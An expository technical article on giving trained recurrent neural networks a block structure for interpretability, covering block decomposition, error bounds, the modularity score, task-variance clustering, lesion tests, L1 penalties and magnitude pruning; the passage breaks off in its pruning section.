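# Wiring costs, sparsity and pruning as ways to give trained recurrent networks a block structure

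## Recurrent networks and what it means for one to split into blocks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network for sequences, such as sentences, pieces of music or series of measurements. It reads a sequence one element at a time, and with each element it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which is its only record of what came before. Engineers have used RNNs for forecasting, translation and speech recognition, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of neural circuits. Training adjusts the connection weights until the outputs are right, but it doesn't reveal how the network produces those outputs. Interpretability researchers try to work this out.

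One proposal is to train the network so that its hidden units form groups with few connections between the groups. An investigator could then study the groups one at a time. Several training methods are meant to produce such groups: penalizing the size of the weights, pruning small weights, penalizing long connections between units that have positions in space, and swapping units during training. All of these methods target the matrix of recurrent weights.

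### The update rule

The simplest kind of RNN follows two equations:

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + W_in u(t) + b)

o(t+1) = W_out h(t+1) + b_o

Here h(t) lists the activities of the n hidden units at step t, u(t) is the input at that step, and b is a list of constants, one per unit. The recurrent weight matrix W has n rows and n columns. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight by which unit j at one step influences unit i at the next. The activation function φ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The second equation is the readout, which gives the output o as a weighted sum of the hidden activities.

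In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained a network of this form on 20 simple cognitive tasks modelled on animal experiments. It had 53 inputs, 400 hidden units and 17 outputs, which gives 21,200 input weights, 6,800 output weights and 160,000 recurrent weights. Only the recurrent weights, W, carry information from one step to the next. If W were zero, the hidden state would depend only on the latest input.

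A dense W is hard to interpret because nearly every entry is nonzero. One unit influences another through a single weight after one step, but through any of 400 intermediate units after two steps and along 160,000 routes after three. If φ is linear, multiplying W by itself adds up these routes, and the network becomes a classical time series model with a well-developed theory, as Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParaRNN*. If φ is nonlinear, the strength of a route also depends on how active the units along it are. Tanh, for example, responds steeply near zero and hardly at all near its limits, so the same weight can have a large effect at one moment and almost none at the next. Cai and colleagues add that the difficulty grows with the size of the hidden state.

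### Exact blocks

The numbering of the hidden units is arbitrary. Anyone may relabel them, and as long as the rows and columns of W, the rows of W_in, the entries of b and the columns of W_out move along with the labels, the outputs stay the same. W has an exact block structure if some relabelling brings all its nonzero weights into square blocks along the diagonal. In symbols, with P a permutation matrix (a matrix that only reorders a list),

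P W Pᵀ = diag(W₁, W₂, …, W_K).

Each block then evolves without the others, and the proof takes a few lines. Write g = P h for the reordered state. Applying P to both sides of the update rule gives g(t+1) = P φ(W h(t) + W_in u(t) + b). Because φ treats every entry by itself, it makes no difference whether one reorders the list before or after applying φ, so P can move inside the brackets. Since Pᵀ undoes the reordering, h(t) = Pᵀ g(t), and therefore

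g(t+1) = φ(P W Pᵀ g(t) + P W_in u(t) + P b).

Now look only at the rows that belong to block k. Outside the block these rows of P W Pᵀ contain zeros, which leaves

g_k(t+1) = φ(W_k g_k(t) + V_k u(t) + b_k),

where V_k and b_k are the rows of P W_in and P b for that block. No other block appears on the right-hand side. The state of block k at step 1 depends on its own state at step 0 and the input, its state at step 2 depends on its own state at step 1 and the input, and so on to the end of the sequence. Cai and colleagues derive the same decomposition for a network whose blocks the designer fixes in advance: it amounts to several small RNNs that run side by side on one input.

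The argument depends on φ being elementwise. If the update also divided each unit's activity by the total activity of all units, the blocks would affect each other again, regardless of which entries of W were zero. The argument also depends on P only reordering the units, because a change of basis that mixes units commutes with φ only when φ is linear.

A small example shows how a block structure can hide in a table. Take four units with no input and no constants, and these recurrent weights:

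| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| to 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| to 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

To find exact blocks, start at any unit and follow the nonzero weights in either direction. From unit 1 they lead to unit 3 and from there only back to unit 1, so these two form a block. Units 2 and 4 form the other. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4 the table becomes:

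| | from 1 | from 3 | from 2 | from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| to 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

In this example, units 1, 2 and 3 start at 1 and unit 4 starts at 0, and φ leaves numbers unchanged to keep the arithmetic simple. Units 1 and 3 both move to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, then to 0.81 and 0.729, so they act as a fading memory. Unit 2 goes from 1 to 0, −0.64, 0 and 0.41, while unit 4 goes from 0 to 0.8, 0, −0.51 and 0. These two units oscillate with a period of four steps, and the oscillation dies away. (Cai and colleagues base their analysis of recurrent dynamics on just these two patterns, exponential decay and the damped wave.) If unit 2 starts at 5 instead of 1, units 1 and 3 still pass through 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. With tanh for φ, the first step would give 0.72 instead of 0.9 and 0.66 instead of 0.8, but neither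 pair would affect the other.

### What the blocks still share

Blocks that don't influence each other can still have strongly correlated activity when they receive the same input, so correlation is weak evidence of a connection. For example, if a pulse excites units 1 and 2 at the same moment, their activity rises together, and someone who recorded only that activity might think the units were connected.

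The readout also couples the blocks. The output is a sum with one term per block, and training reduces the error of the whole sum, so each block's weights adapt to what the other blocks contribute. Two blocks may end up computing the same thing, or one may cancel part of the other's contribution. When the output is fed back as the next input, as in a text generator that takes in its own last word, each block also affects the others through u(t), even though W has no connections between them.

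If we add one weight of 0.3 from unit 3 to unit 2 in the four-unit example, the matrix looks similar but becomes block-triangular, meaning that all the weight between the blocks lies on one side of the diagonal. One block then drives the other and receives no input from it. Units 1 and 3 behave exactly as before, but unit 2 is now at 0.3 instead of 0 after one step, and at −0.37 instead of −0.64 after two. A network that stores a cue in one group of units and compares it with a later stimulus in another group might well take this form. An investigator can still analyze the driving block alone, then treat its activity as another input to the driven block. However, removing the driving block now also disturbs the driven block, while removing the driven block leaves the driving block intact.

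### Approximate blocks

Ordinary training methods seldom produce exact zeros outside the diagonal blocks of a weight matrix. More realistically, most of the weight lies within the blocks and a little is scattered elsewhere. The modularity score measures how strongly a matrix shows this pattern by comparing the weight inside the blocks with the share expected by chance. An investigator needs to know how much error comes from ignoring the weights outside the blocks.

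Ando and Simon (1961) studied the same problem in economics. Their paper, *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, deals with what they called nearly decomposable systems, whose matrices have elements close to zero everywhere except in certain submatrices along the diagonal. They represented the short-run behavior of such a system with a set of independent subsystems, one for each submatrix, and its long-run behavior with an aggregate system that has a single variable for each subsystem. They did this partly to justify economists' habit of studying one market while ignoring its weak links to the others.

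Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, illustrate the idea with an insulated building with two floors and two rooms on each floor. Heat passes easily between rooms on the same floor and slowly between floors. The two rooms on a floor soon reach a common temperature, almost unaffected by the other floor. The slow flow of heat between floors then gradually brings the temperatures of the two floors together, and by that time one average temperature per floor is enough to describe the building.

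The accuracy of the approximation depends on the internal properties of the subsystems as well as on how weakly they are linked. For stochastic systems, *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) expresses the accuracy as a function of the strongest coupling between subsystems and of each subsystem's conditioning and indecomposability. An RNN needs a separate argument because its φ is nonlinear, but there too the internal dynamics of the blocks matter as much as the coupling.

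Split the reordered matrix into two parts, W = D + E, where D holds the weights within blocks and E the weights between them. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let D have norm ρ, with ρ below 1, let E have norm c, and let the hidden state h(t) of the intact network never exceed length H. Suppose also that φ is 1-Lipschitz, which means that it never moves two numbers further apart than they were; tanh has this property. Now run the intact network and a cut copy, with E set to zero and state ĥ(t), from the same starting state on the same inputs. At each step

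‖h(t+1) − ĥ(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖D(h(t) − ĥ(t)) + E h(t)‖ ≤ ρ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖ + cH.

The inputs and constants have dropped out because both copies receive the same ones. Each step shrinks the old error by at least the factor ρ and adds at most cH of new error. Starting from zero, the error after t steps is at most cH(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻¹), and this sum never exceeds

cH / (1 − ρ).

*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) proves a lemma of the same form for two settings of a recurrent network's weights. The lemma requires each step to shrink the difference between any two states by at least a fixed factor under both settings, while the derivation above requires this only for the cut network. Bousquet and Slotine give a continuous-time counterpart, in which the lasting error is proportional to the size of the disturbance divided by the rate at which the effect of the starting state decays.

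With c = 0.01 and H = 1 the bound behaves as follows.

| ρ | Steps within which the cut network halves any difference between two states | Bound on the error from cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1.0 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |

The coupling is the same in every row. At ρ = 0.9 the error is at most a tenth of the largest activity. At ρ = 0.99 it may be as large as that activity, so the formula no longer rules out that the cut network has lost everything the intact one held. The error is smaller for short sequences. After ten steps at ρ = 0.99 it is still below 0.1. Ando and Simon made the same distinction between the short run and the long run.

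An example with two units shows that the bound can be exact. Each unit keeps 0.99 of its own activity and receives 0.01 of the other's, and φ is again the identity. If both start at the same value, they hold it forever, since 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. Without the two weights of 0.01, each unit loses half its activity in 69 steps and eventually decays to zero. The pair's lasting memory therefore depends on the connections that looked negligible.

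The same holds for networks with long memories. Miller and Hardt show that a tanh network whose full matrix W has norm below 1 cannot have long-term memory, because inputs far enough in the past hardly change the state. If one input can shift the state by at most 1, then at a norm of 0.9 all inputs more than 66 steps old together change it by less than 0.01. At a norm of 0.99, the same is true of inputs more than 917 steps old. So a network that keeps a cue indefinitely must have a W of norm 1 or more. Since the norm of W is at most ρ + c, c must be at least 1 − ρ, which makes the bound H or higher. If ρ reaches 1, there is no bound. The formula therefore gives little assurance that cutting the blocks apart is harmless in the networks where one would most like to locate a memory.

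That guarantee is for the worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. If we add a weight of 0.01 from unit 3 to unit 2 in the original four-unit example, the bound allows an error of 0.17, but the actual error peaks at about 0.012. Also, not every useful network needs a long memory. Miller and Hardt retrained tanh networks with the norm of W constrained to be below 1, and on four benchmarks these networks did about as well as unconstrained ones: equally well on Bach chorales and on labelling the words of airline queries, slightly better at predicting words, and slightly worse at predicting characters. They take equal performance to mean that either the task requires no long-term memory or the unconstrained network has none.

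Outside the range of the guarantee, predictions based on the parts can be wrong about the kind of behaviour as well as its size. In a version of Bousquet and Slotine's building example, an air-conditioning unit between two rooms on different floors has its thermostats connected the wrong way round, so it drives the rooms' temperatures apart. Bousquet and Slotine calculate a critical strength of coupling between the floors, below which the building is guaranteed to behave as the sum of its parts. In simulations at half that strength, it did. At two and a half times the critical strength, the building had several resting states where the approximation predicts one, and at five times it was often unstable.

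A plot of W can also give a false impression of c. Suppose a network has 400 units in two blocks of 200, and every weight between the blocks is 0.001, which would be invisible beside weights of 0.5. Because these weights all have the same sign, their norm is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. With random signs it would be closer to 0.03. H also grows with the number of units, since the state of 400 tanh units can have a length of up to 20.

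### Three kinds of module

The definition of a block so far depends only on the network's weights. The word "module" also has two other meanings, and treating the three as interchangeable causes much confusion.

A structural module is a group of units with stronger connections to each other than to the rest of the network; a diagonal block of W is the clearest case. A functional module is a group of units, or a subspace of their activity, that serves one task or part of a task, and whose removal mainly harms that task or part. The definition includes subspaces because single units often take part in several things at once. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), for example, units responded to mixtures of motion, colour and context, but removing suitable combinations of their activity affected decisions about motion and colour separately. A spatial module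 is a group of functionally similar units that lie close together. It can exist only if the designer gives the units positions, as Liu and colleagues did when they placed their 400 units on a 20 by 20 grid. They use the term "anatomical modularity" for functional groups that are both strongly interconnected and close together.

A group of units can easily have one of these properties without the others. Units 1 and 3 of the four-unit example are a perfect structural module, but they have no function if the readout gives them no weight. A set of units with no connections to one another can look like a functional group only because they all follow the same input. Liu and colleagues warn that groups found from activity alone may reflect correlations in the inputs and could disappear when those correlations change. Position is the property least related to the others. Relabelling the units of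 an ordinary RNN changes nothing, so nothing in its training favours putting similar units side by side.

### The case for blocks

The hope is that structural modules will also be functional ones, which would make the network easier to interpret. One benefit would be having fewer weights to explain. A dense network of 400 units has 160,000 recurrent weights, while eight separate blocks of 50 units have 20,000 in total, and each block's 2,500 can be studied separately. Cai and colleagues argue that a block-diagonal W also makes the dynamics easier to analyse, because a single entangled mechanism becomes a sum of components that can be characterised one by one. They also report that their network, with its blocks fixed by design, predicted about as well as an ordinary RNN on three sequence tasks, so strict separation need not reduce accuracy.

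Separate blocks also make experiments easier. An investigator can take one block out of the network, feed it chosen inputs and observe its behaviour without simulating the remaining units. If the investigator deletes a block instead, the other blocks run as before, so any resulting errors are due to the loss of that block's contribution to the output. In a dense network, a deletion changes the activity of nearly every remaining unit, which makes the damage much harder to attribute. Liu and colleagues see a further use in learning, because a group of units bound together by recurrent connections is a lasting mechanism that could be reused for later tasks.

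The shape of W alone doesn't guarantee any of this. A nonlinear block of 50 units can still be hard to understand, and if the network spreads every task over all eight blocks, understanding one block completely doesn't explain how the network performs any of the tasks.

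## Measuring structural and functional modules

Structural and functional modules require different measures. Researchers usually measure structural modules with the modularity score Q, which comes from the study of social, biological and information networks.

### The modularity score

Q is the share of connection weight that lies inside modules, minus the share that would lie there by chance. Leicht and Newman (2007), in *Community structure in directed networks*, worked out the version for networks whose connections have a direction, as those of an RNN do. Let A_ij be the absolute value of the weight from unit j to unit i. Let k_i^in be the total weight arriving at unit i (a row sum of A), k_j^out the total weight leaving unit j (a column sum), and m the total of all entries. Then

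Q = (1/m) Σ_ij [A_ij − k_i^in k_j^out / m] δ(c_i, c_j),

where c_i is the module of unit i, and δ is 1 if the two units share a module and 0 otherwise.

The subtracted term is the connection weight expected if every unit kept its total incoming and outgoing weight but the weight were distributed at random. Unit i would then receive a fraction k_i^in/m of the total weight k_j^out that unit j sends out. A connection from a unit that sends little to a unit that receives little therefore adds more to Q than an equally strong connection from a unit that sends a lot to one that receives a lot, because its expected weight is lower.

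Adding up the terms module by module gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

Q = Σ_s [w_s/m − (in_s/m)(out_s/m)].

Here w_s is the weight inside module s, and in_s and out_s are the total weights its units receive and send, including internal connections.

In the four-unit network with the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4), the absolute weights add up to 3.4, with 1.8 in the first pair and 1.6 in the second. No connections run between the pairs, so the share of weight inside modules is 1. The share expected by chance is (1.8/3.4)² + (1.6/3.4)² = 0.502, so Q is only 0.498 even though the two blocks are completely separate.

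### Translating a reported Q

The reason is easiest to see with K modules of equal weight. Suppose each module sends and receives the same share of the total, 1/K, and a fraction f of all weight runs between modules. The share inside modules is 1 − f. By chance, each module would hold (1/K)(1/K) of the weight, and K such modules would hold 1/K together. Therefore

Q = 1 − 1/K − f.

*Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) derives the same expression for a ring of equal modules with single links between neighbours.

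| Fraction of weight between modules (f) | Q for K = 2 | Q for K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | – | 0 |

For a reported Q and K modules, the fraction of weight that runs between modules is f = 1 − 1/K − Q. A Q of 0.4 means that 10 percent of the weight runs between modules if there are two of them, and 35 percent if there are four. Readers need K to tell these cases apart, which matters because the error bound for cutting blocks apart depends on the weight between them.

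The maximum modularity, Q, is lower when modules hold unequal shares of the total connection weight. If one module holds 90 percent of the weight and another holds the remaining 10 percent, with no connections between them, Q is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18.

One-way connections can cause the opposite error, making the formula's value of Q too low. Suppose connections are placed at random within and between two groups of equal size. Half the weight runs between the groups, all of it from group 1 to group 2. Group 1 then sends three quarters of the total weight and receives one quarter, and group 2 does the reverse. The share expected inside the groups is 3/16 + 3/16 = 0.375, so Q is 0.125, although the formula gives zero for f = 0.5. Leicht and Newman tested a milder form of this case with 32 nodes. Their method put all but one node in the right group, while a method that ignored direction failed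 to find the groups. Those groups had as many connections between them as chance would give, so finding groups this way does not guarantee blocks that can be studied one at a time.

### Searching for the best partition

Researchers don't know the modules of a trained network in advance, so they look for the division of its units that gives the highest Q and report the best value they find. Ten units can be divided in 115,975 ways and a hundred units in more than 10¹¹⁵, so researchers use methods that find a good division without checking every one.

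The most popular method for maximizing modularity, Q, is the Louvain method. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023), a retrospective by its inventors, describes the algorithm. Each unit starts in its own module. The algorithm takes one unit, calculates how much Q would change if the unit joined each of its neighbours' modules, and makes the move that raises Q most, or leaves the unit in place if no move raises Q. It goes through all the units repeatedly until no single move raises Q. It then collapses each module into one node, sums the weights between modules, keeps the weight within each module as a connection from the node to itself, and repeats the process on the smaller network. It stops when Q no longer rises.

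In the four-unit network, four separate modules give a Q of 0.04. Joining unit 1 to unit 3 raises Q to 0.14, and then joining unit 2 to unit 4 raises it to 0.50. Joining all four would lower Q to zero, as a single module always does, so the search ends with the two pairs.

The method is fast because each step needs only local information, but it can stop at a division that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. It visits the units in random order, so two runs on the same network may give different divisions. Leicht and Newman instead split the network in two according to the signs of an eigenvector's entries, move single units between the groups, and split again until Q no longer rises. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024) used a deterministic routine for directed networks on trained RNNs. The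 routine comes from the Brain Connectivity Toolbox, a neuroscience software package.

### How Q can mislead

**Signed weights.** The formula needs weights that are zero or positive, a condition that *On the Complexity of Newman's Community Finding Approach* (2011) includes in its definition for weighted directed networks. RNN weights have both signs. With the signed weights of the four-unit network, the 0.8 and −0.8 of the second pair cancel, the total becomes 1.8, and Q is exactly zero even though the two blocks are perfectly separate. Taking absolute values avoids this, but it treats inhibition and excitation alike. Keeping only the positive weights is worse here because two groups that strongly inhibit each other would look unconnected.

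A search over the many possible divisions of a sparse network will find one that looks modular even when the connections were placed at random. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) give an example with 200 nodes, where each pair is connected with probability 0.02. In a random division into seven modules, each module would contain about 8 links. The best division has about 36 in each, which makes Q roughly 0.5. This is higher than the 0.3 to 0.4 that Fortunato and Barthélemy mention as the level above which people usually take modules to be real, although this network has none.

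For n nodes and connection probability p, Guimerà and colleagues propose the approximation

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√n) (2/(pn))^(2/3),

which agreed well with their searches on sparse but connected graphs. It gives these values:

| Average number of connections per node | Q for 100 nodes | Q for 400 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The formula is for undirected links that are either present or absent, so it is only a guide for an RNN, but the direction of the effect is clear. Removing connections at random until each unit has 4 instead of 20 roughly triples Q without organizing the network. Q also depends on network size. At a fixed density of 5 percent, the approximation gives 0.43 for 100 nodes and 0.19 for 400. A method that makes a network sparse will therefore tend to raise Q whether or not it produces useful blocks. Sheeran and colleagues found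 that Q rose during training both in spatially embedded networks and in networks with only an L1 penalty, which applies equally to every connection.

**Small modules.** Merging two modules raises Q if the weight between them exceeds the weight expected by chance. If each module has a share a of the total weight, this threshold is 2a² of the total. It is 12.5 percent for two modules with a quarter of the weight each, but only 0.22 percent for two with a thirtieth each, so a single link between them may be enough. Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this with a ring of 30 fully connected groups of five nodes, with one link joining each group to the next. The correct division has K = 30, f = 30/330 and Q = 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives K = 15, f = 15/330 and a higher Q of 0.888.

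They advise looking inside every module that a search returns, since it may contain smaller ones. Another remedy is a resolution parameter, which multiplies the chance term so that larger values favour smaller modules. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) showed in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that when modules differ widely in size, a value high enough to separate the small ones breaks up the large ones. In some of their test networks, no value recovered modules that other methods found easily. A network that needs 100 units for one task component and 5 for another could well have this problem.

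### Local wiring and the choice of null model

Networks whose units have positions in space can also have a high Q without having natural modules. In a 20 by 20 grid where each unit is connected to its four nearest neighbours, the wiring is the same everywhere, so there are no natural boundaries. If the grid is cut into 16 squares of 25 units, one fifth of the links cross between squares, ignoring the edges of the grid, and Q is 1 − 1/16 − 1/5 = 0.74. Four perfectly separate modules would score 0.75. Moving all the cuts two units to the right would give different modules with practically the same score. Guimerà and colleagues derive general formulas for such lattices and conclude that being embedded in a low-dimensional space is enough to give a network high modularity.

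A penalty on long connections favours local wiring, so a high modularity score (Q) after training may show only that the penalty worked. To test whether the network also has modules, an investigator has to compare it with a null model, a set of randomized networks that keep some of its properties and scramble the rest. Blondel and colleagues note that the choice of null model is open in principle and should depend on what constrains the connections.

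For a spatially embedded RNN, a fair null model preserves both unit strengths and connection lengths. One way to build it is to sort all pairs of units by distance, swap weights only between pairs that are about equally far apart, and accept only swaps that leave each unit's total incoming and outgoing weights nearly unchanged. The investigator then runs the same search for the best partition on each of, say, a thousand scrambled copies. If the trained network scores higher than nearly all of them, it has modules that local wiring doesn't explain. The usual comparison, with copies that preserve only the strengths, can't show this, because a plain grid with only local connections would also pass it easily.

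### Task variance and functional clusters

The standard measure of what the units do, rather than how they are connected, comes from Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained RNNs on 20 tasks and asked whether their units specialized. Liu and colleagues later trained networks on the same tasks.

In each task, the network sees one or two stimuli, each with a direction on a circle, and must respond in some direction or hold still. Stimuli arrive through two channels, called modalities, which might stand for motion and colour. One further input per task tells the network which task to do. The suite has five families:

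| Family | Tasks | What the network must do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | Respond towards the stimulus, in one version after a delay |
| Anti | 3 | Respond in the opposite direction |
| Decision-making | 5 | Respond towards the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli; in two versions, ignore one modality |
| Delayed decision-making | 5 | Make the same comparisons with a delay between the stimuli |
| Matching | 4 | Respond or hold still depending on whether two successive stimuli have the same direction, or the same category |

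The task families share components by design. For example, delayed versions require memory, and both decision-making families require comparing strengths. A network could have separate units for each task, use all its units for every task, or have units dedicated to the shared components.

To see which of these happened, Yang and colleagues calculated the task variance of every unit for every task. They ran the trained network without noise on many stimuli, computed the variance of each unit's activity across stimuli at each moment, and averaged this over the trial, excluding the time before any stimulus appeared. If a unit's activity at some moment is 0.2 for half the stimuli and 0.8 for the other half, its variance at that moment is 0.09, whereas a unit that stays at 0.8 for every stimulus has a variance of zero. The measure therefore misses units that only signal which task is on or how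 much time has passed, even if the network needs those units to do the task.

Each unit had a list of 20 numbers, and they divided each list by its largest number so that only the pattern across tasks mattered. They grouped similar lists with k-means, which sorts points into k groups around k averages. They tried every k from 2 to 30 and kept the one with the best silhouette score, which compares a unit's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Their main example, a network with 256 units, had about 15 groups, most of which served a recognizable subset of tasks.

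The number of clusters depended heavily on the activation function. It ranged from 2 to 30 among 256 networks with different settings. More than 80 percent of the networks with softplus or ReLU, functions that keep rising as the input grows, had more than five clusters. About 80 percent of those with tanh or a version of tanh cut off at zero had two. Two was the smallest number the procedure could return, so it may well mean no clusters at all. An L1 penalty on the weights had much less effect. The comparison is incomplete, however, because no simple RNN with either tanh function learned all 20 tasks. The successful tanh networks all had a more complicated, gated update rule.

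Two tasks A and B can be compared with one number per unit, the fractional task variance. This is the unit's task variance in A minus its task variance in B, divided by their sum. It is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for a unit that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. As a null model, Yang and colleagues mixed the activities of all units with a random rotation, which preserves the overall geometry of the activity but destroys any special role of single units, and then recalculated the measure. The distributions for the real units looked clearly different from those for the rotated activity.

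### Lesions and double dissociation

Task variance measures how much a unit's activity varies, but that activity can vary with the stimulus without contributing to the answer. To test whether a group of units is necessary for a task, researchers remove the group and measure performance again. Yang and colleagues did this by zeroing all the group's weights to other hidden units and to the output.

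Each cluster of the example network was removed in turn, and the network was then tested on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialized for the Anti family. Two others supported decisions about the first and second modality, respectively. Another was selective in both decision-making and delayed decision-making, which suggests a shared component for comparing stimuli. The clusters seemed to correspond to components of tasks more than to individual tasks.

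Neuroscientists regard a double dissociation as the best evidence that two functions rely on separate machinery. In a trained network, this means that removing one group of units, X, harms task A and spares task B, while removing a different group, Y, harms B and spares A. The first result alone isn't enough to establish a functional module. If removing X lowers accuracy on A from 95 to 60 percent and leaves B at 93, X may serve A, or A may be more fragile than B, so that any damage would show there first. But A's fragility can't explain why removing Y harms B and spares A.

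Yang and colleagues found a double dissociation between two tasks that present the same kind of stimuli but differ in which modality the network must ignore. They identified three groups of units: those active mainly in the first task, mainly in the second, and equally in both. Removing the first group made the network fail the first task but not the other decision-making tasks. Removing the second group made it fail the second task but not the first. Removing the third group impaired all the decision-making tasks.

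The connections between these groups show how much functional modules can differ from blocks. Among units that preferred similar stimulus directions, each of the first two groups excited itself, strongly inhibited the other, and excited the third. An investigator could remove the first two groups separately and get clear results, but couldn't have studied either one as if the other were absent. If Q were computed from absolute weights, the mutual inhibition would count as weight between modules.

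The size of a drop in accuracy is also easy to misread. Yang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it fell within 36 degrees of the target, so a random direction would be right one time in five. On the two tasks just described, a network that never learned to ignore the wrong modality still reached about 75 percent. A fall from near 100 to 75 percent could therefore mean that the network has entirely lost the ability to ignore it. Removing a large group also does more damage than removing a small one, whatever the units compute, so the natural control is to remove the same number of units at random.

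*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* compares selectivity and lesions in networks trained on 11 of these tasks. Its index of double dissociation is higher when removing the units specialized for each task harms that task, and lower when it harms the other task. For an Anti task and a decision-making task, removing the specialized units of a softplus network gave an index of 0.59. In a tanh network, 30 percent of the units looked specialized by their fractional task variance, but removing them harmed the other task so much that the index was 0.00, which indicates no modularity at the level of units.

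### Testing for clusters in space

If the units have positions, functional clusters may also form patches. Some units of the same cluster will be neighbours by chance, so Liu and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether more of them were neighbours than chance would explain. They grouped the units by task variance, then calculated the average size of the clusters in space and the fraction of isolated units, meaning units with none of their eight neighbours on the grid in the same cluster. They then shuffled the positions of the important units at random 10,000 times and recalculated both numbers each time. On this test, a trained network has spatial modules if both its numbers are lower than those of nearly all the shuffled networks. Networks trained with brain-inspired modular training met this criterion, while those trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty were similar to their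 shuffled copies.

The test rules out only a random arrangement, so it has the same problem as Q on a grid. If the function of units changed gradually across the grid, k-means would still divide them into clusters that form neat patches. The network would pass the test even though it has no boundary anywhere. The test also does not use the recurrent weights, so the patches need not be structural modules.

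A more direct check is to calculate Q for the functional clusters instead of for the best partition a search can find. This avoids inflating Q by choosing the best of many partitions, and shuffling the cluster labels among the units shows what Q to expect by chance. If a search finds a partition with a Q of 0.5 while the functional clusters have a Q near zero, the network may have both structural and functional modules, but they consist of different units.

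## L1 penalties and magnitude pruning

The simplest way to look for blocks is to remove as many weights as possible while the network can still do the task, then check whether the remaining weights fall into groups. L1 penalties and magnitude pruning can both be used to remove the weights. Most researchers who study these methods want smaller and faster networks, so they report much more about accuracy than about modules.

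### The soft-threshold update

With an L1 penalty on W, training minimizes

L + λ Σ_ij |W_ij|

instead of the task loss L alone. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a positive weight the penalty has slope λ, and for a negative weight −λ, regardless of the weight's size. If η is the learning rate, each training step therefore pulls every nonzero weight towards zero by the same amount, ηλ. A penalty on the squared weights (L2) behaves differently. Its pull is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight gets small and never finishes the job.

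The soft-threshold update applies this pull in a way that can produce exact zeros. It first takes an ordinary step on the task loss, which gives v = W_ij − η ∂L/∂W_ij. It then moves v towards zero by α = ηλ and stops if it gets there:

T(v, α) = v − α if v > α,
T(v, α) = 0 if −α ≤ v ≤ α,
T(v, α) = v + α if v < −α.

This formula gives the value of w that minimizes ½(w − v)² + α|w|, a compromise between staying near v and having a small weight. For positive w, the slope of that expression is w − v + α, which is zero at w = v − α. This solution is positive only if v is greater than α. Similarly, for negative w the slope is zero at w = v + α, which is negative only if v is less than −α. If v lies between −α and α, the expression rises on both sides of zero, so the minimum is at zero.

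Once a weight is zero, v equals −η ∂L/∂W_ij, and the update keeps it at zero as long as |∂L/∂W_ij| ≤ λ. A connection therefore stays absent unless a small weight there would reduce the loss by more than λ per unit of weight.

### Why ordinary training leaves small weights

Programmers often add the penalty to the loss and run gradient descent on the sum. Langford, Li and Zhang (2008), in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient*, explain that this rarely gives zeros because each update adds two floating-point numbers, and very few pairs add up to exactly zero. Suppose that ηλ is 0.001, a weight starts at 0.0025, and the task loss does not depend on it. Gradient descent takes the weight to 0.0015 and 0.0005, after which it alternates between −0.0005 and 0.0005. The soft threshold takes it to 0.0015, 0.0005 and then 0, where it stays.

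In practice the loss gradient also changes from one batch of examples to the next, which keeps small weights moving. *Learning Intrinsic Sparse Structures within Long Short-Term Memory* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem with a related penalty on LSTMs, a kind of RNN with gates that control what the hidden state keeps. Many groups of weights came close to zero but didn't stay there, so in the language model, every weight smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude was set to zero after each batch.

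Following the nonzero weights from unit to unit, as in the four-unit example, finds a single block if tiny weights connect everything. The investigator therefore has to choose a cutoff, and even a low one may not be safe. For example, weights of 0.0001 between two blocks of 200 units can have a norm of 0.02. With ρ = 0.99 and H = 1, the earlier bound then allows an error of up to 2 from cutting them.

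### Pruning by magnitude

Magnitude pruning makes the cutoff part of the training procedure. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, describe a version that has become standard:

1. Train the dense network for a while.
2. Rank the weights of a matrix by absolute value.
3. Build a mask, a matrix of the same shape, with 0 for the smallest fraction s of the weights and 1 for the rest. Multiply each weight by its entry in the mask.
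4. Continue training. The masked weights contribute nothing and receive no updates.
5. After some number of steps, raise s and return to step 2. When s reaches its target, freeze the mask and train the remaining weights further.

The fraction s follows a cubic schedule. If pruning starts at step t₀ and takes place every Δt steps, n times in all, then

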